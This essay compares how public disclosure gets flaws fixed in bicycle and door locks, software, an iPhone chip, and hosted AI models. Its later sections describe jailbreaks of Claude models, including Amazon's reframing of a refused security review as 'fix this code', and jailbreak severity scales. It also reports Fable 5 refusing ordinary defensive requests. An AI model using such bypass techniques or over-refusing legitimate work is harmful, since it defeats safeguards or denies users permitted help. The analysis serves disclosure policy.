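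Even this recall did not reach every owner. By March 2005 a little over 90,000 people had registered for the exchange, and Kryptonite had sent about 50,000 prepaid labels. Kryptonite did not say how many tubular locks it had sold, but a Canadian lawyer was seeking compensation for "hundreds of thousands" of people who owned locks from various brands. Some forum members still saw the old locks on expensive bicycles in March. Companies had asked to buy the returned locks and resell them in countries where people might not know about the problem. Kryptonite refused and said it would destroy the locks.

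### Why bump keys brought no recall

A bump key is a specially cut key that, when tapped, makes the pins in an ordinary door lock jump for an instant. According to Security Laboratories, a website that presents the work of the lock expert Marc Weber Tobias, the method dates to an English patent of about 1925, and burglars in Denmark used it in the 1980s. In January 2005, the Dutch lock-pickers Wels and Gonggrijp reported in *Bumping locks* that it also opened many expensive locks, usually in under 30 seconds and with little training. In *Flaw in Pin-Tumbler Locks*, Schneier (2005) expected such research to lead to "some major advances in technology".

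The Dutch consumers' association then tested locks that the police recommended. Wels, who helped with the test, reports in a forum post, *Dutch bumpkey test by consumer reports NL* (Barry, 2006), that experienced lock-pickers opened 47 of 60 models within three minutes. People with no experience opened 22 of those 47, although most of the models were rated to resist burglars for five to ten minutes. The number of models tested is uncertain, since Lockwiki gives 70 and Tobias (2020), in *Lock Bumping; A Threat to Physical Security?*, gives more than 80.

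The news reached the United States in the summer of 2006, when Tobias spoke about bumping at the Def Con hacker conference and on television. The American locksmiths' association called him irresponsible and denied that bumping was a real problem. *Key Bumping Makes the News*, a trade article in Locksmith Ledger, took the problem more seriously but blamed the lock-picking hobbyists, saying "the damage has been done". By then, anyone with a credit card could order nine ready-made bump keys for $14.99.

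Security Laboratories reports that lock makers "scrambled to deal with the issue" and that two sets of American product standards later included resistance to bumping. A supplier of lock parts began testing pins that might resist the method. These changes helped people who bought new locks, but no exchange like Kryptonite's followed for the locks already on people's doors. Locksmith Ledger recommended high-security locks, which most customers had to special-order at their own expense, and Tobias and others found that they could bump some of those too.

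Bump keys may well have endangered more people than the pen trick. Tobias estimated that they put millions of rented mailboxes in the United States at risk. But nearly every maker had used the same basic design for over a century, so no single brand stood to lose customers to a safer rival. A recall would also have meant changing the locks on millions of doors, whereas a cyclist could post a lock back to its maker. Publicity helped owners most when one company took the blame and already had a replacement.

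### How fast software makers respond

Software makers can repair their products far more cheaply than lockmakers can, and researchers have measured how publicity changes the speed of repairs. The main study, *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* by Arora, Krishnan, Telang and colleagues (2010), combined records from CERT/CC and SecurityFocus, the company that hosted Bugtraq. It measured how long makers took to release patches for public flaws and for those still private.

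By one estimate, disclosure made a maker with no patch yet nearly two and a half times as likely to release one on a given day. Makers also responded faster to severe flaws, and more slowly to flaws that CERT/CC had not disclosed. Open-source developers released patches faster than companies that keep their code private.

To illustrate the main result, suppose a maker has a 1% chance of releasing a patch on any given day while the flaw is private, and a 2.5% chance once it is public. Users then wait an average of 100 days for the patch if the flaw stays private and 40 days if it is published. Under the simple test set out earlier, publication lowers harm only if the rate of attacks while the flaw is private would be more than 40% of the rate after publication. If users take another 30 days to install the patch in either case, the waits become 130 and 70 days, and the threshold rises to about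 54%.

The study supports Schneier's view that publicity speeds up repairs, but the 2.5 figure may not reflect publicity alone. Some flaws become public because attackers are already using them, and makers would probably have hurried to fix those anyway. On the other hand, many makers who heard about a flaw privately from CERT/CC knew that CERT/CC would publish it after 45 days. Without that deadline they might have been slower, and the effect of publicity would have looked larger.

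Publicity also costs makers money. Telang and Wattal (2007) studied 147 announcements in *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Software Vulnerability Announcements on Firm Stock Price* and found that the maker's shares fell by about 0.6% on average. The fall was larger when the maker had no patch ready. A maker who expects publication on a fixed date therefore has a reason to finish the patch by then.

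Arora, Telang and Xu (2008) reached a similar conclusion with a mathematical model in *Optimal Policy for Software Vulnerability Disclosure*. In the model, a maker left to itself usually releases a patch later than is best for society, because its customers bear part of the harm. A body such as CERT/CC can correct this by shortening the period before publication. Giving the maker longer does not always produce a better patch.

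Project Zero's record is consistent with this. Schoen (2022) reported in *A walk through Project Zero metrics* that makers had fixed 351 (93.4%) of the 376 flaws that the team sent them under its 90-day deadline between 2019 and 2021. They had declined to fix 14 and had not yet fixed the other 11. Google's current figure for the share fixed is over 95%. The average time to a fix was 52 days in 2021, down from about 80 days three years earlier. There is no comparison group, and makers may take a report from Google more seriously than one from a stranger.

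### From a released patch to a protected user

A maker can meet every deadline while its users remain exposed. Schoen separated two stages of repair for 75 flaws in web browsers and WebKit, the component Apple's Safari runs on. The code for this software is public, so anyone can see a fix as soon as developers add it, but users are protected only after the developers release a new version and they install it.

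| Product | Days from report to public correction | Days from correction to release |
|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 5.3 | 24.6 |
| WebKit | 11.6 | 61.1 |
| Firefox | 16.6 | 21.1 |

For WebKit, writing the fix took less than a sixth of the total time. An attacker watching the public code had about two months, on average, to study a fix before the update containing it was released. Publicity about the flaw might do little to speed up the release if the maker ships updates on a fixed schedule.

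Installing fixes takes even longer. In *Security holes... Who cares?* (2003), Rescorla repeatedly tested servers affected by a flaw that OpenSSL's developers had announced and fixed in July 2002. Two weeks after the announcement, more than two thirds were still vulnerable. A worm that exploited the flaw appeared in September and set off a second round of updating, much as Slammer did a few months later. Many administrators apparently updated in response to attacks rather than warnings.

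This delay makes it risky to announce a patch for a flaw that attackers did not know about. In *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure and patching?*, Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006) recorded attacks on honeypots, computers that researchers leave exposed to watch attackers. They reported that a patch for a previously unknown flaw caused a sudden rise in attacks, which then gradually declined, while a patch for an already public flaw reduced attacks at first.

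Automatic updates get fixes to many home users sooner, but not to everyone. Some products need a technician to install the fix, as the Saflok hotel locks did. A disclosure deadline can push the maker to release a fix, but it can do little about customers who are slow to install it.

### A flaw that nobody can patch

In June 2026 the Spanish security firm Paradigm Shift published "usbliter8", an exploit for a flaw in Apple chips. The flaw affects the chips' startup code, which the factory writes permanently into the hardware. TechSpot's *The first unpatchable iPhone exploit in six years targets chips still running* (2026) lists the affected chips as the A12 and A13, used in phones from the iPhone XS to the iPhone 11, and two Apple Watch chips. An attacker needs physical access to the device and a small extra computer. Apple's later chips, starting with the A14, do not have the flaw.

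Magnet Forensics, not Apple, sued over the publication. Magnet sells phone-unlocking tools to police forces and other government agencies. It sued Paradigm Shift and Mario Del Gaudio, one of Magnet's former engineers, in a federal court in Atlanta on 7 July, according to Cult of Mac's *usbliter8 lawsuit forces 'unpatchable' iPhone hack offline*. Del Gaudio had worked on a secret iPhone project at Magnet until November 2024 and later joined Paradigm Shift. Magnet claims that usbliter8 is that project under another name. Mendes (2026) describes the claim the same way in *New lawsuit alleges unpatchable Apple chip exploit was developed using stolen trade*.

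On 21 July Judge Victoria Calvert ordered Paradigm Shift to delete its article and the exploit code. She refused Magnet's request to immediately search the defendants' computers, and noted that Del Gaudio might have recreated the exploit from memory without copying any files. Because this was an emergency order, she did not decide whether Del Gaudio had taken trade secrets.

Sizov (2026) reports in *Фірма, що займається хакерством iPhone, звинувачує колишнього працівника за крадіжку секретів* that Magnet complained that publication had alerted Apple to the flaw and might allow Apple to repair it, which made the flaw less valuable to Magnet's clients. Advocates of disclosure would count the same effect as a benefit. The complaint also shows that at least one company had been exploiting the flaw before it became public.

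Publication could not get the chips repaired in phones Apple had already sold, and the newer chips were already safe. It mainly helps owners decide whether to replace their phones. This matters most to people whose phones might be seized or stolen, some of whom may feel safe because Apple still supplies updates for the iPhone 11.

To make that decision, owners need to know which models are affected and that an attacker must have the phone in hand, but they do not need the exploit code. The court order left the information they need available, because news sites had already reported the affected models. It probably did not remove the exploit from circulation, since the code had been public for more than a month.

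### How developers repair a jailbreak

Developers of hosted AI models, by contrast, can release and install a fix in one step. To fix a jailbreak, a developer usually first confirms that the reported prompt works. It then uses another AI model to write many variants of the prompt, adds harmless requests that look similar, and retrains a safety classifier to tell the two groups apart. The developer tests the new classifier on variants left out of its training and on ordinary conversations before switching it on.

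*Rapid Response* (2024), by Peng, Michael and colleagues, provides the best evidence that a fix can work beyond the reported prompt. They gave several defences only one example of each jailbreaking strategy, along with similar prompts generated by a language model. The strongest defence, a retrained classifier, cut the jailbreaks' success rate more than 240-fold on new prompts that used the same strategies, and more than 15-fold on altered versions of the strategies that it had not seen.

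A 15-fold reduction is large but may not stop a persistent attacker. Suppose a jailbreak worked 60% of the time before the repair and works 4% of the time after. If the attempts are independent, someone who makes 25 of them still has about a 64% chance of succeeding at least once. The developer then depends on monitoring to detect the failed attempts so that it can close the account.

The researchers also chose the altered strategies in advance. A real attacker can study the new defence and design an attack to defeat it, as Nasr and colleagues did. The 15-fold figure therefore describes how well a repair covers related attacks, and it may not hold for new ones.

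Developers also try to find attacks before outsiders do. *A fundamental flaw leaves LLMs strikingly vulnerable to attack* describes how they use AI systems such as OpenAI's GPT-Red to attack other models, then train new models to resist the attacks that worked and similar ones. Jasmine Cui, an independent researcher, objects in the article that this amounts to giving a model a list of things it should not do, and that no list is complete.

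Google makes a similar point when it explains why it doesn't think disclosure programmes are the right way to handle jailbreaks. It thinks jailbreaks need long-term work, which doesn't really conflict with Barton-Cooper and Gleave's reply that a few examples can be enough to block a whole class of them.

The two claims are about different tasks. Making a model that resists every future jailbreak probably needs long-term research, and may be impossible. Blocking a known jailbreak and most of its close relatives takes much less time, as Anthropic showed with its new classifier for Fable 5. Software makers can't prevent every future flaw either, but they still accept reports of the flaws people find. Google's argument gives good reason to expect more jailbreaks after each fix, but it is a weak argument for leaving a reported jailbreak unfixed.

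### A jailbreak marked "resolved"

A fast method of repair helps only if the developer uses it and checks the result. In December 2026 a security researcher reported in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum that a jailbreak of Anthropic's Claude still worked after the company had called it resolved. As iGuRu.gr's *Anthropic* (2026) summarises his account, he and colleagues from CERT/CC's parent institute had described seven jailbreaks that made various models give dangerous information, including instructions for making drugs and weapons. Two worked on Claude, and Anthropic marked both as "resolved" after he reported them.

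A few days before Anthropic's stock market launch, he retried one of them, a jailbreak he calls "Inception", and it worked with exactly the same prompts. He says Anthropic did not answer his reports about it.

CERT/CC's *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (April 2025) had described a jailbreak with the same name. If it is the same jailbreak, Anthropic and other developers had more than a year and a half to deal with it.

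This case does not support Google's view. The researcher reused the old prompts rather than inventing a clever variant that the classifier was not built to catch, and he thinks even a very basic blocklist would have caught them. The failure looks more like an organisational one. Anthropic may have closed the report without a working fix, or fixed one version of Claude and failed to carry the fix over to the next. It may also have decided that the answers were not dangerous enough to block, but "resolved" would then be a misleading label.

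One researcher's experience can't show how often this happens, but it does show why outsiders need to be able to repeat a test after a developer says it has fixed a problem. In software, someone who reports a flaw can check the patch by rerunning the original exploit, and the same check would have exposed this failure at any time. A developer could also test each new model against every previously reported jailbreak before release, as software makers do with old bugs.

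### The price in refused requests

A stricter classifier blocks more jailbreaks but also more legitimate questions. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes an Anthropic prototype that withstood thousands of hours of attacks but refused too many harmless requests to be practical. In automated tests, a later version cut the success rate of jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. It increased refusals of ordinary requests by 0.38 percentage points and the computation required by about 24%.

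Harmless requests greatly outnumber attacks, so even an increase of 0.38 percentage points in wrongful refusals affects many people. If a million people ask harmless questions in a day and 100 others attempt a jailbreak, the classifier wrongly refuses about 3,800 more people and stops at most 100 attackers. Whether this is worthwhile depends on what the 100 could have done. It may be worthwhile to block help with biological weapons, but not to block rude jokes.

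Training a model to refuse forbidden requests hinders legitimate users most when the two kinds of request are nearly identical. In June 2026 Willison quoted an argument that the prompts behind the Fable 5 dispute had worked because they were defensive requests. Programmers ask a model to find a bug, fix it and test the fix, and a model that refuses is worse at protecting software. Retraining cannot separate two requests that differ only in what the user plans to do with the answer.

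Public pressure may push AI developers to block more than they should. A successful jailbreak can become an embarrassing news story, while a student whose biology question goes unanswered will usually just try another model. Lockmakers never faced this problem to the same degree, because a better lock usually still opens with the right key.

### Copies that stay unfixed

The developer of an open-weight model cannot fix the copies people already have. The iPhone flaw is similar, but phones break and people replace them, so the number of vulnerable phones falls every year. Model files do not wear out, and anyone can copy them.

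The owner of a weak lock or an unpatched server is usually the person at risk, so they have some reason to install a fix. But someone who wants to misuse an open-weight model benefits from its weakness and has a reason to keep the old version. Even if a fix is well publicised, only people who were not going to misuse the model will install it.

Publicity can still influence companies that host the model. It can also influence the developer before the next release, while the developer is still deciding what to train the model on and whether to publish the files. But publicity cannot take the faulty copies out of circulation the way Kryptonite's lock exchange did.

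### Where public pressure pays

Public pressure has worked best on software that one known maker can update. Most of the benefit seems to come from the prospect of publication, since makers fix nearly all the weaknesses Project Zero reports before its deadline for publishing them. In those cases, publishing immediately would speed up the fix only slightly and would expose users while the maker worked on it.

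Public pressure can get a weakness in a physical product fixed when the maker has a replacement ready and can afford to give it away. If the whole industry shares the weakness, publicity is more likely to improve the next generation of products than to get existing ones repaired. In that case, publishing an easy way to exploit the weakness puts current owners at risk for the benefit of future buyers.

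Pressure should work well on developers of hosted AI models, because they can protect every user within days or weeks. A public record of how many reported jailbreaks a developer has fixed, and how many still work when retested, would embarrass a slow company without publishing prompts that people could use to attack its model. The record would also need to count the harmless requests that the model refuses. Otherwise, the easiest way for a developer to improve its record would be to make the model refuse more requests of every kind.

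## How dangerous a given jailbreak is

A public record of jailbreaks would also have to separate trivial jailbreaks from serious ones. The term covers any prompt that gets a model to do something its safeguards should have blocked, whether that is pointing out a well-known bug or planning an attack on a power grid. In June 2026 the US government and Anthropic disagreed about how serious Amazon's jailbreak of Claude Fable 5 was, and everyone lost access to the model for more than two weeks.

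### The suspension of Fable 5

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was open to the public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a few partners in Project Glasswing, Anthropic's programme for defensive security work. Anthropic considers Mythos 5 better at finding and exploiting software flaws than any other model and nearly all human experts. A serious jailbreak of Fable 5 could therefore give the public these abilities.

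On the evening of Thursday 11 June, Amazon called administration officials to share its researchers' report. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* adds that at least five other companies called that evening or the next morning. Amazon is a major investor in Anthropic, so it had a financial reason not to exaggerate the problem.

On Friday officials tried to get Anthropic to withdraw the model. At 5.21 pm Eastern time the company received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the Commerce Secretary, requiring a licence before any foreign national, inside or outside the United States, could use either model. The rule applied even to Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 pm it had shut off both models for everyone. CNAS notes that the government had never before used export controls to restrict an AI model.

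Anthropic said the letter gave no details of the security concern. A Bloomberg report carried by News Times (2026) also found no stated basis for the restrictions, though Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. But Freifeld, who covered the letter for Reuters, found that it gave a general reason, the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern might obtain the models.

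The government lifted the ban in stages. On 26 June it let some US organisations use Mythos 5 again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the controls on both models after an evaluation of what he called "the diversion risks now presented" (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic restored Fable 5 to users worldwide on 1 July.

### The government's account and Anthropic's

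Most of the government's account comes from unnamed officials. They said Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model, according to Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*. One senior official blamed the company's "recklessness", and a source familiar with the calls said Anthropic had dismissed the first warnings. An official told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the administration had first asked for a pause and sent the letter only when Anthropic did not agree.

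The same official said the model had to stay locked down until the government had hardened its own national security apparatus, which might take a few weeks. That reason has little to do with any particular jailbreak. If it was the main reason, a better filter on Fable 5 would not have been enough, and the severity of Amazon's technique mattered less than the power of the model.

In July, Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce undersecretary in charge of export controls, told a House committee that the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks (S&P Global, 2026). He said assessing those risks was the job of another part of the department, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). No other agencies had reviewed the decision, and Kessler said none had to.

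Anthropic replied on the night of the ban with its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026). It complained that it had received only "verbal evidence" of a narrow jailbreak, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix any flaws. Anthropic had watched a demonstration that found a few minor flaws, all previously known, and it said that other public models could find them without any bypass. It also argued that if a narrow jailbreak were grounds for recalling a model, hardly any developer could release a new one.

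People close to Anthropic disputed the charge of recklessness. One told Axios that the government had called at 1 pm on Friday and given the company 90 minutes to take the models down, without saying what the threat was. Another told Freifeld that the government had helped test Fable 5 before its release and had approved it.

Both sides agree that officials asked Anthropic to withdraw the model and that it had not done so when the letter came. Much of the rest has been claimed by only one side. Government officials have said that the bypass opened Mythos's full abilities, and people close to Anthropic have said that the government approved the release. Unnamed sources disagree about whether the company refused to fix the problem or never learned what it was.

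Both sides had reasons to be biased. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public. The government had put the company on a national security blacklist earlier that year, after Anthropic refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. Senator Mark Warner, who thinks some export limits on AI may be justified, asked whether hostility to Anthropic was the government's real motive. In a letter of 18 June, the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026) asked the Commerce Department for any evaluations it had made and its criteria for lifting the controls.

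### What outside researchers said

Alex Stamos, formerly Facebook's chief security officer, organised an open letter asking the government to lift the controls. Axios' *Cyber leaders defend Anthropic's banned model* (2026) reported more than 40 signatories by the Sunday evening, and Fortune (2026) soon reported about 100, from companies including Nvidia, Google and Adobe. The signatories argued that taking the best models from defenders without a good reason was dangerous. CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don't think Anthropic's Fable 5 presents a unique threat* reported their view that Mythos-class models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good".

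The signatories know what defenders need from an AI model, but most of them had not read Amazon's report. Anthropic had privately sent Katie Moussouris a copy and asked for her opinion, and she believed she was the only outside expert who had read it.

Moussouris, in *The Fable 5 Export Controls Harm US Cyber Defense*, describes an experiment in which researchers used open-source code with publicly known flaws and new code in which they had planted flaws. They asked Fable 5, Mythos and Opus, an older Anthropic model, to review the code for security problems, and Fable 5 refused. They then asked the models to "fix this code" and turned the answers into scripts that test the repairs, through a process with several manual steps. Moussouris does not think this counts as getting past a safeguard, since defenders find and fix flaws and test the repairs this way every day.

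Anthropic's description differs slightly, acknowledging that in one case the model wrote code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Both descriptions may be accurate, because a script that checks a repair often tries the attack to see whether it still works. But Anthropic later listed exploit development among the uses that Fable 5's classifiers should block, and fixing known flaws among those they should allow. So whether Amazon's finding was minor depends partly on whether the script counts as a test or an exploit.

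Moussouris is well qualified to judge and sits on a technical advisory committee of the department that imposed the ban. But Anthropic picked her as a reader, and she had signed the open letter.

### What Anthropic's tests showed

Anthropic then checked whether weaker models could do what Fable 5 had done for Amazon. Claude Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7 all identified the same flaws. Anthropic tested at least eight models on the one exploit, including Claude Haiku 4.5, one of its smaller models, and all of them could produce the same demonstration.

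Going by these results, Amazon's technique gave attackers almost no uplift, because they could have got the same help elsewhere. Anthropic ran the tests itself, but the open letter's signatories also said that other models could reproduce the findings. Anyone with the Amazon report could check that claim.

However, the tests don't show whether the same prompts would have got Fable 5 to find hard flaws, because Amazon's researchers used flaws that many models can find. If they would have, officials had reason to worry even though the demonstration itself was harmless. Anthropic states that the technique exposed no abilities unique to Mythos, but it gives no results from harder code. It also reports that the weaker models could find the flaws, but not how reliably or at what cost, both of which would matter to an attacker who wants to search thousands of programs.

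Few answers get past Anthropic's updated classifier (under 1% of cases for Amazon's technique), and Anthropic expects those to lack the detail an attacker would need. The company also says that CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and found them extraordinarily strong. The system passes blocked requests to Opus 4.8, one of the models that found the same flaws in Anthropic's tests. If those tests are right, the fix deprived attackers of very little. It mainly hurt programmers, whose harmless requests Fable 5 now blocks more often, much as Moussouris had warned. The fix may still have been worthwhile if it helped persuade the government to lift the ban.

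### The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale

Anthropic blamed part of the confusion on the lack of an agreed way to describe how bad a jailbreak is. Within days of Fable 5's return, Anthropic published a draft severity scale written with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* points out that the scale is based on CVSS, the standard system for scoring software vulnerabilities.

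The Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale has five levels: CJS-0 (informational), CJS-1 (low), CJS-2 (medium), CJS-3 (high) and CJS-4 (critical). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. An assessor scores the jailbreak on four axes and adds up the scores to find the level:

- **Capability gain**, or uplift, is how far the jailbreak takes attackers beyond the tools they already have. The top score of 4 is for output that matches or greatly speeds up an expert and could have severe consequences. The score falls if much of the output is wrong and only an expert could pick out the useful part.
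- **Breadth** is the number of different offensive tasks for which the technique works. A technique that works on a single vulnerability scores 0.
- **Ease of weaponization** is how little skill and effort someone who already has the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
- **Discoverability** is how easily an attacker could get hold of the technique.

Capability gain is about skill at hacking, while ease of weaponization is about skill at prompting AI models. A jailbreak that only a highly skilled prompter can use may still produce work that would impress an expert hacker.

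If the capability gain is zero, the jailbreak is CJS-0, however broad or well known it is. Otherwise, the total sets a minimum level, which the assessor may raise but not lower. The assessor may raise it, for example, because a single output, such as an unknown flaw in widely used software, is dangerous enough by itself, or because the developer cannot fix the jailbreak soon.

*Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) gives two examples of Anthropic's ratings. A publicly shared prompt that switches off a model's safeguards for many kinds of attack is rated CJS-4. A jailbreak that yields the kind of database attack found in common tutorials is rated CJS-0.

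Anthropic's main worked example is Log4Shell, a critical flaw in a very widely used logging component. Suppose someone had jailbroken a model in December 2021, the month the flaw became public, and got it to find Log4Shell before anyone else knew of it. No other tool could have found the flaw, so the capability gain would have been large. Even if the jailbreak had worked for nothing else, and so scored 0 for breadth, the assessor could have raised the level because so much software was at risk.

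If someone jailbreaks a model today and gets the same answer, the capability gain is zero and the jailbreak is CJS-0, because every security scanner already detects Log4Shell. The rating differs only because the tools available to everyone else have changed.

An assessor using the scale would rate Amazon's technique very differently depending on whose facts they accepted. If Anthropic's tests are right, the technique produces little or no capability gain and rates CJS-0. If it unlocked Mythos's full abilities, capability gain and breadth would both be high. An agreed scale would not have settled the dispute in June, but both sides would have seen that they disagreed mainly about capability gain. They could have tested that by trying the technique on harder code.

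### How publication raises the score

A jailbreak's severity depends on what its finder does, because discoverability counts toward it. The following invented example scores every axis out of four for simplicity. A researcher finds a jailbreak that gets a hosted model to help break into many kinds of business software. The output would speed up a competent hacker. The technique takes some skill and several attempts, and the researcher tells only the developer. Later the researcher posts the exact prompts, refined so that they usually work the first time.

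| Axis | Reported privately | Posted in full |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | 3 | 3 |
| Breadth | 3 | 3 |
| Ease of weaponization | 2 | 4 |
| Discoverability | 0 | 4 |
| Total out of 16 | 8 | 14 |

Publication added six points to the score, four because anyone can now find the technique and two because the polished prompts take less skill to use. The model's capabilities are the same in both columns. Since each level is several times more serious than the last, a rise of this size could turn a moderate problem into a critical one. If the researcher had posted only a warning that the model's safeguards fail on this kind of request, the score might have risen by one point or not at all.

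The rise may be temporary. Once the developer blocks the prompts and similar ones, they no longer help an attacker on that model, and the score drops to zero. On an open-weight model, the score would stay high until other tools offered as much help.

Anthropic's draft is unclear about how to score jailbreaks that are secret but easy to find. A technique that a trusted reporter keeps confidential scores 0 for discoverability, while one easy enough to find that it might as well be public gets the full score. Many jailbreaks fit both descriptions. The UK AI Security Institute needed only hours to jailbreak Fable 5, and keeping its method secret would not have stopped another skilled team from jailbreaking the model too. A better rule would base a confidential jailbreak's score on how soon somebody else is likely to find it.

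Giving confidential reports a zero could also weaken private reporting. A finder who keeps quiet lowers the score, and a developer that fixes the highest scores first may leave the jailbreak for later. The finder could move it up the queue by threatening to publish. CVSS reduces this problem by rating a software flaw's basic severity separately from whether exploits are circulating. A jailbreak scale could do the same, with one score for what the jailbreak can do and another for how soon attackers are likely to have it.

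### CNAS's axes and its proposed process

CNAS had proposed its own four axes on 26 June, while Fable 5 was still offline. They overlap with Anthropic's but do not match exactly.

| CNAS's axis | What it measures | Nearest axis in Anthropic's scale |
|---|---|---|
| Universality | Whether the jailbreak works for one prompt, many in one field, or many across several fields | Breadth |
| Depth | Whether it works for a single answer, a conversation, or a long task that the model carries out as an agent | None |
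| Unlocks | How dangerous the content is, and whether it was already available | Capability gain |
| Diffusion | How many people can obtain or reproduce the jailbreak | Discoverability and ease of weaponization |

Depth, or how long a jailbreak keeps working during a task, is a useful addition. A jailbreak that gets one forbidden answer leaves the attacker to do most of the work, while one that lasts through a long task lets the model carry out the attack. Anthropic's scale partly covers depth under ease of weaponization. But depth deserves a separate check because it can change quickly. The UK institute extended its Fable 5 jailbreak from single answers to long tasks within days.

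CNAS focuses more on who should assess the danger, and gives no points or thresholds. It wants CAISI and the National Security Agency (NSA) to meet developers every month to track whether attackers or defenders are ahead. The two agencies would also receive reports of new jailbreaks, reproduce each attack and its variants, and try them on models from different companies. They would then judge the severity, share the result within the government and decide what to make public.

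The government's response would depend on the result. For a mild jailbreak, it might ask only for a patch. For a more serious one, it could ask the developer to correct the safeguards as a whole, or limit access to people with verified identities, before it considered cutting off public access. It could also help protect the systems attackers were likely to target.

In June, this process would have let officials test Anthropic's main claim before they sent the letter, by trying Amazon's prompts on several companies' models. If weaker models had found the same flaws, it would have been hard to use the jailbreak to justify banning only Fable 5.

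A weakness of the plan is that the NSA collects software flaws for its own operations, so it may sometimes want a working jailbreak to stay unfixed. Giving it a say over what the public learns would worry anyone who remembers software makers failing to act on reports of flaws in the 1990s. A published deadline for each case would help.

Companies currently have little guidance. Under an executive order of June 2026, the government asks developers to share powerful models with it up to 30 days before release, but sharing is voluntary. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they do not cooperate. The uncertainty also affects people who find jailbreaks. Pliny gave fear of bans as a reason for withholding his jailbreak in July.

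### Who does the scoring

A developer that scores jailbreaks of its own model has an interest in low scores, particularly when a high one could lead to a ban. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that developers already dispute how severe the findings reported to them by Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, are. The developers also decide alone when to update their safeguards and do not promise to act on any given finding.

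The rule that nobody may lower the total score gives only limited protection, because the developer supplies the individual scores. If an assessor scores capability gain at zero instead of one, the assessment ends and the other axes are not counted. Outsiders are also least able to check the developer's score on this axis, since they may not know what the model can do without its safeguards.

The work has since moved from one company to the Frontier Model Forum, an association of AI developers, which proposed a jailbreak rating system in November 2026. The system is also modeled on CVSS and grades capability gains, scope and ease of deployment (Ferreira, 2026, *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains*). A standard shared by competitors makes it harder for one company to adjust the definitions in its own favor. A company could still understate the severity of jailbreaks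 in its own models. To prevent that, the finder or an independent tester would need to publish a score too, with reasons for any difference.

### Which tools count as the baseline

Uplift is a sensible test of severity, but people can apply it to different things. An official told Axios that the administration did not see other models as threats because they fell short of Mythos's level. The open letter's signatories answered that AI had been writing working exploits at superhuman levels since the previous year. The official was comparing the whole model with its rivals, while Anthropic was comparing what Amazon had obtained with what rivals could produce. Both could be right, because Mythos could be uniquely dangerous even if this jailbreak produced nothing that rівals couldn't.

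It is also unclear whether a jailbroken rival model counts as an existing tool. FAR.AI tested what it would cost to reliably jailbreak four leading models into helping with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that breaking Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro cost less than $300, while the safeguards of Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the same tests. An assessor who treats a jailbroken Grok as a widely available tool will find that a new jailbreak of Fable 5 adds less to what attackers can already do.

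That approach can leave developers with no need to hurry. Suppose attackers can jailbreak five equally capable models. Each jailbreak adds nothing to what attackers can already do with the other four models, so all five score zero, even though fixing all five models would take the ability away altogether. Assessors could avoid this by comparing each jailbroken model with rival models whose safeguards are working, but they would then overstate how much fixing one model achieves.

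The baseline will also keep rising. Moussouris expected many foreign and open-weight models to match Fable 5 and Mythos within months. When they do, jailbreaks of Fable 5 will score lower, even though attackers will be able to do more damage than before. A low score means only that fixing that jailbreak would help little.

### Biological and chemical weapons

Anthropic designed its scale for cyberattacks, and several of the scale's assumptions fail for biology. An assessor can measure cyber uplift in an afternoon by giving other models the same code and running what they write. Nobody can safely test instructions for a pathogen that way, so the assessor has to rely on experts' opinions.

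The Log4Shell example also depends on defenders learning as much as attackers. Once everybody knows about a software flaw, scanners can detect it and owners can install the patch, so a jailbreak that reveals it can reasonably score zero. If instructions for a biological weapon became equally well known, a jailbreak that revealed them would also score zero, even though the danger would then be greatest.

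Breadth is also a poor guide. A jailbreak that yields complete instructions for only one pathogen would score at or near 0 on that axis. The assessor could use discretion to raise the level, but would then be treating the most important case in biology as an exception. CNAS's axes suit biology better because they cover several fields and directly measure how dangerous the content is.

The emphasis on expert-level output would also need to change for biology. In cyberattacks, the greatest worry is often that a model speeds up people who are already skilled. In biology, a model that guides a determined beginner past the hardest steps may be worse, because it adds to the small number of people who could make a weapon at all. A biological scale could score how much it would cost someone without training to get complete and correct instructions. FAR.AI's test already measures one part of this,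 the cost of getting past the safeguards.

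## Whether AI developers can be told

Someone who reports a jailbreak privately needs to reach the people who can block it, get an answer from them, and be free to speak about it afterwards. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 12 systems for reporting AI flaws and concluded that AI was decades behind software. In August 2026, Barton-Cooper and Gleave argued that many people who find jailbreaks have no safe way to report them.

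### Where a finder can send a jailbreak

OpenAI pays for biological jailbreaks through a private programme. In July it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and must sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA) if accepted. An earlier version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), required one prompt that got the model to answer five test questions without triggering moderation. Its NDA covered all prompts, answers, findings and communications. OpenAI's public Safety Bug Bounty covers problems such as hidden text that hijacks an AI agent, but excludes jailbreaks.

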